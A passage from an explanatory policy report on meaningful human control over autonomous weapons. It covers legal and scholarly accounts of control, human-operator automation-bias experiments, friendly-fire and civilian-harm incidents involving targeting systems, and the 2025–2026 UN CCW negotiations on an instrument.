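On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control and is clearly culpable because of it. Control is therefore necessary for the acceptable use of a weapon, but not sufficient.

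### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its operation

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, holds that users need "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects, and proposes practical measures. Users can limit the weapon's targets, area and operating time, and require it to shut down safely if something goes wrong. They can choose a place without civilians or keep civilians away. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

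Boulanin and colleagues expect users to combine these measures, relying more on some when others are weak. They consider supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings, and a road that civilians use is neither static nor predictable. When the link drops, supervision ends, and certainty has to come from the other measures. But food trucks still use the road, and fog has impaired the sensors that the munition uses to apply its target profile. On this account, the munition should break off the attack. Some existing weapons cancel their mission or self-destruct in situations outside their programming.

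Experts at a 2019 workshop for the project disagreed about the reason for such limits. Some saw the limits as a response to immature technology that could become unnecessary as weapons improved. Others argued that IHL requires people to make judgements in context, however good the machine is. Both groups accepted the same three kinds of measure, so their disagreement matters little when a munition cannot identify vehicles in fog. It would matter a great deal if the munition could identify them perfectly.

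### The ICRC's case on predictability

The ICRC believes the law requires commanders to judge every possible strike in advance, and argues that they can do this only if they can predict how the weapon will behave. It compares autonomous weapons with guided munitions, whose users must know whether a munition steers by satellite signals or by laser. An enemy can disrupt satellite guidance with false signals and laser guidance with smoke. The ICRC argues that users of an autonomous weapon must similarly understand how its sensors and algorithms work and whether darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect them.

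The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal, if its design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output. It is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation. An attack with a generally lawful weapon can also be indiscriminate if the user cannot foresee the weapon's effects in the circumstances, which the ICRC compares to blind firing. The same munition might therefore be lawful to use over an empty desert in clear air but not over a road in fog.

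The ICRC also says, in an example much like the road, that activating a weapon against a certain type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Taken literally, this might forbid the launch even in clear air, because the invented software flags 1% of civilian vehicles, which outnumber military ones 19 to 1. On a less literal reading, the launch's legality would depend on how likely a mistaken strike is, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt the law allows.

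Predictability is different from accuracy. If a commander knows a weapon's typical mistakes, limits on its use can allow for them, as in Trumbull's school-bus example. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes may be harder to use safely if nobody knows what causes them. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms, whose performance can be predicted only as probabilities. Artillery crews also work with probabilities, because shells scatter around the aiming point. However, a person chose that point, and the scatter does not suddenly grow when fog hides the target.

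A confidence gate can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, even while it reduces errors. The commander has to foresee which vehicles will use the road and how the software will score each one in fog. A rule against firing below a certain visibility is easier to understand, since the commander can compare it with the weather forecast.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states in August to preserve requirements for predictability and for testing in realistic, variable environments. It also repeated the ICRC's call to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A target profile for armoured vehicles formally meets this restriction, but it may not protect trucks in fog, because the munition has to apply it using impaired sensors.

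### Control before the final moment

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, argues that the debate focuses too much on the operator. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that gives Ekelhof's own views, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of heavy cloud and rain. Military staff have already validated the target and assessed the risk to civilians. The pilot flies to within range and releases the bombs when the computer suggests, probably without seeing the compound.

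The pilot, viewed in isolation, resembles the person with the light bulb, so Ekelhof asks whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, which many people make at different stages of targeting. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes a similar argument about the designers of an autonomous weapon and the planner who authorises its use in a particular environment.

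The F-16 case shows that people can retain control even when nobody can see the target at the last moment. People had identified the building before take-off, and it could not move while cloud hid it. But nobody has identified the vehicle on the road, so the munition has to do so through the fog. Armed forces often attack such fleeting targets through "dynamic targeting", which leaves less time for analysis. Ekelhof notes that pilots on these missions receive only the information they need and may not even know what type of target they are attacking.

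Boulanin and colleagues warn that distributing control can also dilute responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that meaningful control does not require a person to start each attack at the last moment, but they doubt that existing military procedures are enough. Commanders would have to assess the weapon's software, its vulnerability to tampering and the training of its operators, and they may be unable to do this even if they have a formal duty to.

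### Is the phrase too vague, or unnecessary?

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof also objects that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become a catchphrase that only appears to resolve the problem. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, international consensus extends only to the principle that humans must retain responsibility.

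Some supporters respond by making the standard more specific. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes assessing weapons by time, geography and discernment. On the road, time and geography are limited to one hour and ten kilometres, but fog weakens the munition's ability to discern its target. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies that control has always meant the structures through which people manage war, not physical control of the weapon, a position close to Ekelhof's. This broad definition is useful in fog only if those structures include rules about when the weapon must stop.

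Another objection is that the concept adds nothing to IHL. The British government said in 2013 that existing law was sufficient and that it had no plans to call for a ban. Article 36 replied that Britain should support a treaty explicitly prohibiting fully autonomous weapons if it thought the law already did so, and that if it thought the law allowed them, this was a further reason to add an explicit requirement for meaningful control.

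In the fog, this objection has some force, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target already covers much of what is required under the accounts of control. The two would differ more clearly for a munition that never misidentified a vehicle and flew over a desert without civilians. Its use might comply with IHL, as long as no crew tried to surrender. Boulanin and colleagues describe an ethical view on which a strike on a tank could still be wrong, because nobody specifically decided to kill the people inside or had a chance to show them mercy. A strict version of this view would rule out autonomous weapons except perhaps against unoccupied military targets such as missiles.

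### Three designs for the road

The munition's designers could add a confidence gate that refers doubtful targets to an operator or makes the munition abort. Alternatively, the commander could limit where, when and what the munition can attack, so that civilians are out of reach even when the software is wrong. The works discussed here do not assess these exact designs, but their arguments imply the following answers.

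| Account | Gate refers doubtful targets to a person | Gate makes the weapon abort | Limits keep civilians out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Acceptable for strikes that a well-informed operator approves, but not for high-scoring targets that bypass the operator | Acceptable as a safeguard, but people still lack control over the remaining strikes | Possibly acceptable, if users understand the sensors and the limits are tight enough to control each attack |
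| Horowitz and Scharre | Acceptable if the operator has enough information to judge legality | Acceptable if realistic tests show that it works and the launch decision was informed | Acceptable if the commander understands the weapon and the area |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Acceptable if the operator can judge the target and understands their responsibility | Acceptable if the weapon aborts when it can no longer track the facts | Acceptable, because designing the environment can preserve control |
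| Boulanin and colleagues | Useful while the link works, but rarely enough alone | Useful as a fail-safe, but rarely enough alone | Essential, usually with supervision as well |
| ICRC | Not enough where civilians are present | Not enough where civilians are present | Acceptable for objects that are military by nature, with effective supervision |
| Ekelhof | Acceptable as one part of a wider process | Acceptable if people set the rule as part of that process | Acceptable if people make the critical decisions beforehand |

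If a munition refers targets to an operator only when its confidence score is low, the operator never reviews a truck that the software has confidently misidentified. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Asaro's condition would require the munition to refer every target, whatever its score. Referral also requires a working link to an operator who can learn something that the software cannot.

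Aborting works without a link. It also fits most accounts of meaningful human control, because they demand control over the use of force and a munition that aborts uses none. However, the armoured vehicle it spares may go on to kill someone. The main weakness is the trigger, because a gate based on confidence will not make the munition abort if confidence stays high in fog. Low measured visibility and loss of contact would be more reliable triggers, but neither would stop a strike on a misidentified truck in clear air with a working link.

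Limits on place and time can protect civilians without improving the software. On the invented road in fog, 39% of flagged vehicles are military, and the stricter gate raises this to 75%. If the commander kept the original gate but chose a stretch of road with half the civilian traffic and just as many military vehicles, the military share would be 56%. To match the stricter gate, the commander would have to avoid about four-fifths of the civilian vehicles. If only 10 of the original 950 civilian vehicles remained, 98% of flagged vehicles would be military. Combining the stricter gate with a four-fifths reduction in civilian traffic would give about 94%.

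These limits are hard to achieve on this road. The commander probably cannot set up roadblocks in enemy territory, and stopping the trucks would cut off the town's food. The commander may be able to attack the column beyond the turning to the town, or may have to use another weapon. Barriers can also fail. Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and warning signs around landmines did not adequately protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. A munition that destroys itself after an hour does not remain dangerous for years, as mines do, but civilians can still enter the area during that hour.

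A geographical limit also depends on navigation. If an enemy spoofs the munition's position, it may fly over the town while its software places it inside the permitted area. The commander can reduce this risk by launching so far from the town that the munition would run out of fuel before reaching it.

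## Can a human operator correct what the machine gets wrong?

People can correct a machine's mistakes if they have independent evidence about the target, the skill to interpret it and enough time. An operator who receives an uncertain target may have none of these and see only the same grey image that the software processed. In experiments, people often accepted wrong advice that they could not check, and showing them the machine's confidence helped only sometimes.

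### How good the operator has to be

The earlier calculation of when a weapon should ask its operator assumed that the operator always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the operator wrongly approves a share a of civilian vehicles and wrongly rejects a share r of military ones. As before, p is the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target, and W, M and D are the penalties for a wrongful strike, a missed target and asking. The expected cost of asking is then

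D + (1 − p)·a·W + p·r·M

The expected loss from holding fire is p·M. Suppose W = 19, M = 1 and D = 0.2, as before, and the vehicle is equally likely to be military or civilian. If the operator rejects one military vehicle in ten, asking has a lower expected loss than holding fire only if the operator approves fewer than about 2.6% of civilian vehicles, or one in 38. If the operator approves more than that, the munition should hold fire without asking.

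This standard is hard to meet because a confidence gate refers the vehicles that the software found hardest to classify, and people may find the same ones hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which, for this reason, showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions. An operator's accuracy on ordinary traffic may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on referred vehicles.

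People outperform some military software on average. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Analysts would probably also do worse in bad weather, so these figures do not show how much a person would add in those conditions.

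Time also limits what an operator can correct. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who supervise armed drones. If a drone lists targets rapidly during combat, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly labelled a threat. The operator of the munition over the road could use some of its remaining 15 minutes of flight to look again, but only while the radio link works.

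### Experiments with aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), using a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

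Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

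Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with moderate experience and 16% for those with the most. Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer in harder rounds, which suggests that people rely on a machine more when their own view is worse. Describing the AI as well tested increased the likelihood of a change by 1.7 points.

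Changing an answer was sometimes right, since some of the advice was correct. The participants also had little skill of their own. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against visible features. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Across all easier rounds with AI advice, whether correct or wrong, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.

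The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this rate probably overstates the participants' aversion to algorithms. The number of trials used to calculate it roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which participants already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. For the same reason, the reported rates of switching to wrong advice may be too low.

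The cadets' training may explain their better results, though the experiment did not test this. They were volunteers from one course, not experienced operators, and took the survey three years after the civilians. Participants in both studies had to answer before they saw any advice. An operator who receives a referred target would normally see the software's label first, which could make independent judgement harder.

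### Advice that people cannot check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people who had no way to verify a robot's advice. In a simulated drone mission, 135 participants saw eight grey images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

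Participants' first answers were correct 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to guessing. Those who reversed their answer had initially rated their confidence at 49 on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. The task mainly tested memory, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design it to imitate real military identification. But an operator trying to identify a vehicle in fog is in a similar position, since looking at the image again may not show what the vehicle is.

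The invented road example shows how this behaviour could weaken human review. Suppose an operator reviews every vehicle the software flags in fog, and on their own judgement would approve 90% of the military vehicles and 10% of the civilian ones. The last row of the table assumes the same operator defers to the software in 58.3% of disagreements.

| Who decides | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Military share |
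|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |
| Operator who judges independently | 27 | 4.8 | 85% |
| Operator who often gives way | 28.7 | 29.7 | 49% |

An operator who judged independently would prevent 90% of the wrongful strikes, but one who often deferred to the software would prevent less than 40%. Even the 90% figure is optimistic for fog, because it assumes the operator can recognise 90% of the trucks that fooled the software.

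### Does showing the machine's confidence help?

Participants in the aircraft experiments were told how well tested the adviser was, whereas a confidence gate produces a score for each object. Most studies in which people see such scores use civilian tasks, and their results conflict.

Some studies found that showing people an AI's confidence scores helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), users diagnosing breast cancer trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer to reach a diagnosis when its confidence was low. That paper also cites a study in which pilots who saw live updates of an AI's confidence were less likely to follow it blindly.

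Other studies found that confidence scores change how much people trust an AI without improving their decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which participants predicting people's incomes trusted the AI more when its confidence was higher. There was no evidence that the scores made their predictions more accurate. Expressing uncertainty in words can have a similar effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research in which hedged answers made people accept less of the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct.

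A confident machine can also make people more confident in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured this effect on a seven-point scale in an experiment with about 200 participants. People were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI was more certain, but only about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was correct.

Adding an explanation does not necessarily help. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by always following it.

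If the machine's accuracy drops much further than its confidence, as in the cloud tests by Lehmann and colleagues, an operator who sensibly gives more weight to high confidence scores will still approve many errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns

US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another friendly-fire shootdown killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

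In both cases the Patriot software made the first error, classifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, while established practice favoured the automated settings.

The British accident inquiry into the Tornado's loss, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The aircraft's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have exposed the mistake. They inferred that a missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general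 threats, not on spotting false alarms.

A Patriot crew could refuse to fire, but this crew had little evidence beyond the system's display. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The US Navy's inquiry found that radar and transponder data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing steadily along a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They had also associated it with a military code, which probably came from another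 aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left.

The first error was therefore human. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can cause, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But the inquiry's account is at least as consistent with the crew misreading correct data as with their deliberately rejecting it. The ship's large displays did not show the aircraft's altitude, so crew members had to read changing numbers on smaller screens under extreme stress.

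More trust in the software could have worsened the Patriot accidents, while closer attention to the system's data could have saved Flight 655. A general instruction either to trust machines more or to trust them less would therefore not have prevented both kinds of accident. Each crew needed a quick way to check its first interpretation against other evidence.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. Automated target recognition is not known to have played a part. US forces had intelligence that Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla in another attack, and drones followed such a car for about eight hours. The video showed men loading containers into the car. The people watching inferred that the containers held explosives, but the driver was an aid worker and the containers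 held water.

In this strike too, the first error was human. The US Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed it, blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but an observer could easily have missed the child.

The people involved had clearer images and far more time than the operator of the munition would have. But they watched hours of video without correcting their mistake, because they interpreted ordinary behaviour in light of their first suspicion. An operator shown a vehicle already labelled "armoured vehicle" could make the same mistake.

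### The school in Minab

The February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, Iran, reportedly resulted from the outdated record described earlier, not from poor visibility or a weapon that chose its own target. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, though other counts differ.

Early reports mostly blamed the strike on an Iranian school on human error and old data. In March, Reuters (2026) cited two sources who said outdated targeting data might explain the strike. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more probable. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that human reviewers could miss the mistake because they had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old satellite images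 with current ones.

Later reports gave software a larger role. In September, ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, said Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images contributed to the strike. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information.

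A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The claim that staff relied on Maven too much could still be true, because they could have expected the software to perform a check it was never meant to perform.

Another account suggests that staff did receive warnings. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, and the sources said officials bypassed them for "expediency". The two accounts could both be true, for example if they involved different staff or software, but the remedy would be to tell staff the software's limits if they trusted a check that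 did not exist, and to make the warnings binding if they ignored them.

It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to choosing the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended it, and says that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. If both are right, a human approved Maven's recommendation, and human approval is supposed to make it safe to use an uncertain recommendation.

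The Pentagon has not published findings that could settle these questions. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in October that the inquiry had been almost finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reportedly told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, O'Connor reported. The outdated record is the best supported explanation, since it appears both in accounts that blame people and in those that blame AI. The claims about overreliance on AI depend mainly on unnamed officials.

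### When people catch errors

People sometimes catch dangerous machine errors. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The satellites had actually detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov could not see a better image, but he used knowledge of nuclear strategy that the detection software did not take into account.

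An operator could use outside knowledge in the same way on the foggy road, for instance if they knew that food trucks left for the town every morning at that hour. The software's designers could help by displaying such information and its date beside the image, but a second sensor that fog does not affect would help more.

Training and interface design can also encourage people to check the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make people examine it critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust. An interface could, for example, ask the operator to classify the vehicle before showing the software's label, as in the aircraft experiments.

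Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a hundred correct matches in clear air may have stopped checking by the time fog makes errors more likely. Exercises that include false matches could counter this, and would address the training gap that the British inquiry found among the Patriot crew.

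Operators also need to learn how their past decisions turned out. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports evidence that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Such checks are difficult with a loitering munition because the strike destroys its camera. Unless another drone or someone on the ground examines the wreck, the operator may never learn that the "armoured vehicle" was a truck, and may approve the next strike with more confidence.

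## What have states agreed in the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

In September 2026, states agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed that the instrument should be legally binding. The talks produced a proposed ban on using an autonomous weapon when its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects, which could rule out some attacks in fog or under jamming. The December 2025 draft had no explicit rule for cases of doubt about a target, and the chair's account of later changes does not mention one.

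### From expert meetings to a rolling text

CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 their Fifth Review Conference set up the GGE to continue the work.

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. The parties affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. One principle directly concerns degraded perception. Under it, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. It does not cover what a commander should do if the safeguards fail.

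In November 2023 the parties gave the group until the end of 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands' diplomatic briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this mandate a carefully crafted formula. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept it, since an instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had just called for a legal instrument by 2026. *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, objected that the group would now work until 2026 without negotiating one.

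The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the emerging agreement in a "rolling text", which he revised between rounds of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so every clause was still open to negotiation.

Support for turning the rolling text into an instrument grew during the talks. In September 2025, 39 CCW parties and three observer states declared in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. By August 2026, more than 70 states had taken this position, including 66 CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were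 just over half of the 128 CCW parties, and a single objection can block a decision in this forum.

### Uncertain perception in the December 2025 text

The December text would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The word "anticipated" makes the need for foresight explicit. In the last week of talks, Singapore's delegate defended the word, arguing that IHL concerns a weapon's expected effects and does not require perfect prediction.

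Before launching the munition over the foggy road, a commander would have to anticipate how often it might mistake a food truck for an armoured vehicle. If fog is likely and the commander has only test results from clear air, the clause arguably forbids the launch.

Two ambiguities weaken the clause. First, it does not define "effects". If the word covers only blast and fragments, a small munition would satisfy the clause in any weather. If it also covers which object triggers the attack, compliance depends partly on the weapon's perception. The ICRC's view that an attack can be indiscriminate when civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it supports the wider reading. Second, the clause does not specify whether "use" ends at launch or continues through the flight, which determines whether unforecast fog can make a lawful use unlawful partway through.

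Other clauses list measures that states "should" take to keep control. States should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", which the ICRC interprets as objects that are military by nature.

Limiting the number of engagements is particularly useful against errors that repeat. On the invented road, in fog and with the stricter confidence gate, one strike in four would hit a civilian vehicle. A system that could attack 20 times without new authorisation would hit five civilian vehicles on average, compared with one if it had to stop after four attacks. The loitering munition destroys itself in its first strike, so this limit matters more for guns and for launchers that hold many munitions.

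Under the clause on deactivation, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A munition that destroys itself after an hour might therefore comply even if its radio link fails after 30 minutes and nobody can stop it for the remaining 30. The clause does not require the weapon to abort when it loses contact or when its sensors deteriorate.

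Under the text, states should also make sure that commanders and operators understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, through training and through tests that include realistic simulations of operational environments. The text doesn't specify which conditions to simulate or set a minimum accuracy, though a realistic simulation for a weapon meant for European roads in winter would surely include fog. It also calls for measures against automation bias and bias in datasets, "as much as possible". The measures against dataset bias could cover a training set with many pictures of tanks and few of food trucks.

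The December text has no explicit rule on doubt about a target. It refers to distinction and precautions, so parties to Additional Protocol I would still have to apply the Protocol's rules on doubt. But the text would not settle how much doubt rules out an attack, or whether those rules bind states that are not parties to the Protocol. It also has no equivalent of the 2019 principle on hacking and spoofing.

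### What changed in 2026

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists a further rolling text of 5 June, a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. According to a UN transcript, the chair later told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the group had adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September. The table compares the December text with the changes that the chair, the ICRC and other participants described. Where the table names a draft, states could have changed the wording before adoption.

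| Subject | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition still in the July draft |
| Types of targets | Only "military objects" | Restriction to objects military by nature gone by July |
| Number of engagements | Among the limits that states should set | Missing from the chair's wording in the last week |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Required in the July draft; clarified on 3 September |
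| Testing | Realistic simulations | Realistic and variable environments in the July draft |
| Users' understanding of the weapon | States should ensure it | On 3 September, only that users can understand |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Deleted on 3 September |
| Doubt about a target, or failing sensors | No express rule | No rule mentioned in the chair's account of the changes |

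In January, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) recorded a complaint that predictability, traceability and reliability had dropped out of the text. By July the text again required all three, along with explainability. The ICRC considered this requirement essential and read it together with the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms of IHL. According to the UN's automatic transcript, on 3 September the chair kept the terms but added an explanation of what they meant in this context.

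On the same day he softened the clause about users' understanding, reasoning that states can ensure that something is understandable but cannot guarantee that a person understands it. A manual that explained the munition's error rates in fog might satisfy the new version even if the commander had never opened it. The December version would have required more, because it also aimed at what the commander actually knew.

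The most disputed late deletion was a paragraph on production and trade. Under the December text, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with IHL, with a narrow exception for training and developing countermeasures. The chair explained that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked diluting existing obligations. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and suggested that future negotiations could return to it. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia also wanted the text to address the risks of such weapons being transferred or diverted.

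Without that paragraph, the elements still address the use of a weapon whose behaviour in fog nobody can predict, but they no longer restrict building or selling one. A state buying the weapon could fill part of this gap by conducting a legal review before adopting it, if that state knows how it performs.

The definition also changed. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted version, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without human intervention and in a way that results in loss of life. The December text had expressly included systems used without killing anyone, and the new wording may cover them too. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that capability governs the whole definition, and that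 the group had not adopted proposals to base it on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final draft requires only that the components operate together. Sari argues that this could bring remote sensors and data-processing systems within the definition. In a networked force, one system may find a target, another may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change during an operation. If the munition over the road relied on a distant radar to detect targets through fog, the radar might count as part of the weapon system, and the states' commitments would then cover its errors. Sari adds that it is unclear whether states intended the definition to be this broad.

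### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use and effects of autonomous weapons. In the last week of talks, the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and dealt with context in a separate paragraph on factors such as the operational setting and the weapon's capabilities. The chair moved the word "human" as a concession to states that feared the old phrase would require someone to supervise the weapon continuously.

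Israel's delegate made this argument most directly in the United Nations transcript. He accepted that people may exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. But he argued that the single concept "human judgement and control" could lead readers to expect human control throughout the operation. The United Kingdom supported the new order for a different reason. It regards human mechanisms as only one part of the controls a weapon may need, and considers it critical that humans make the legal judgements.

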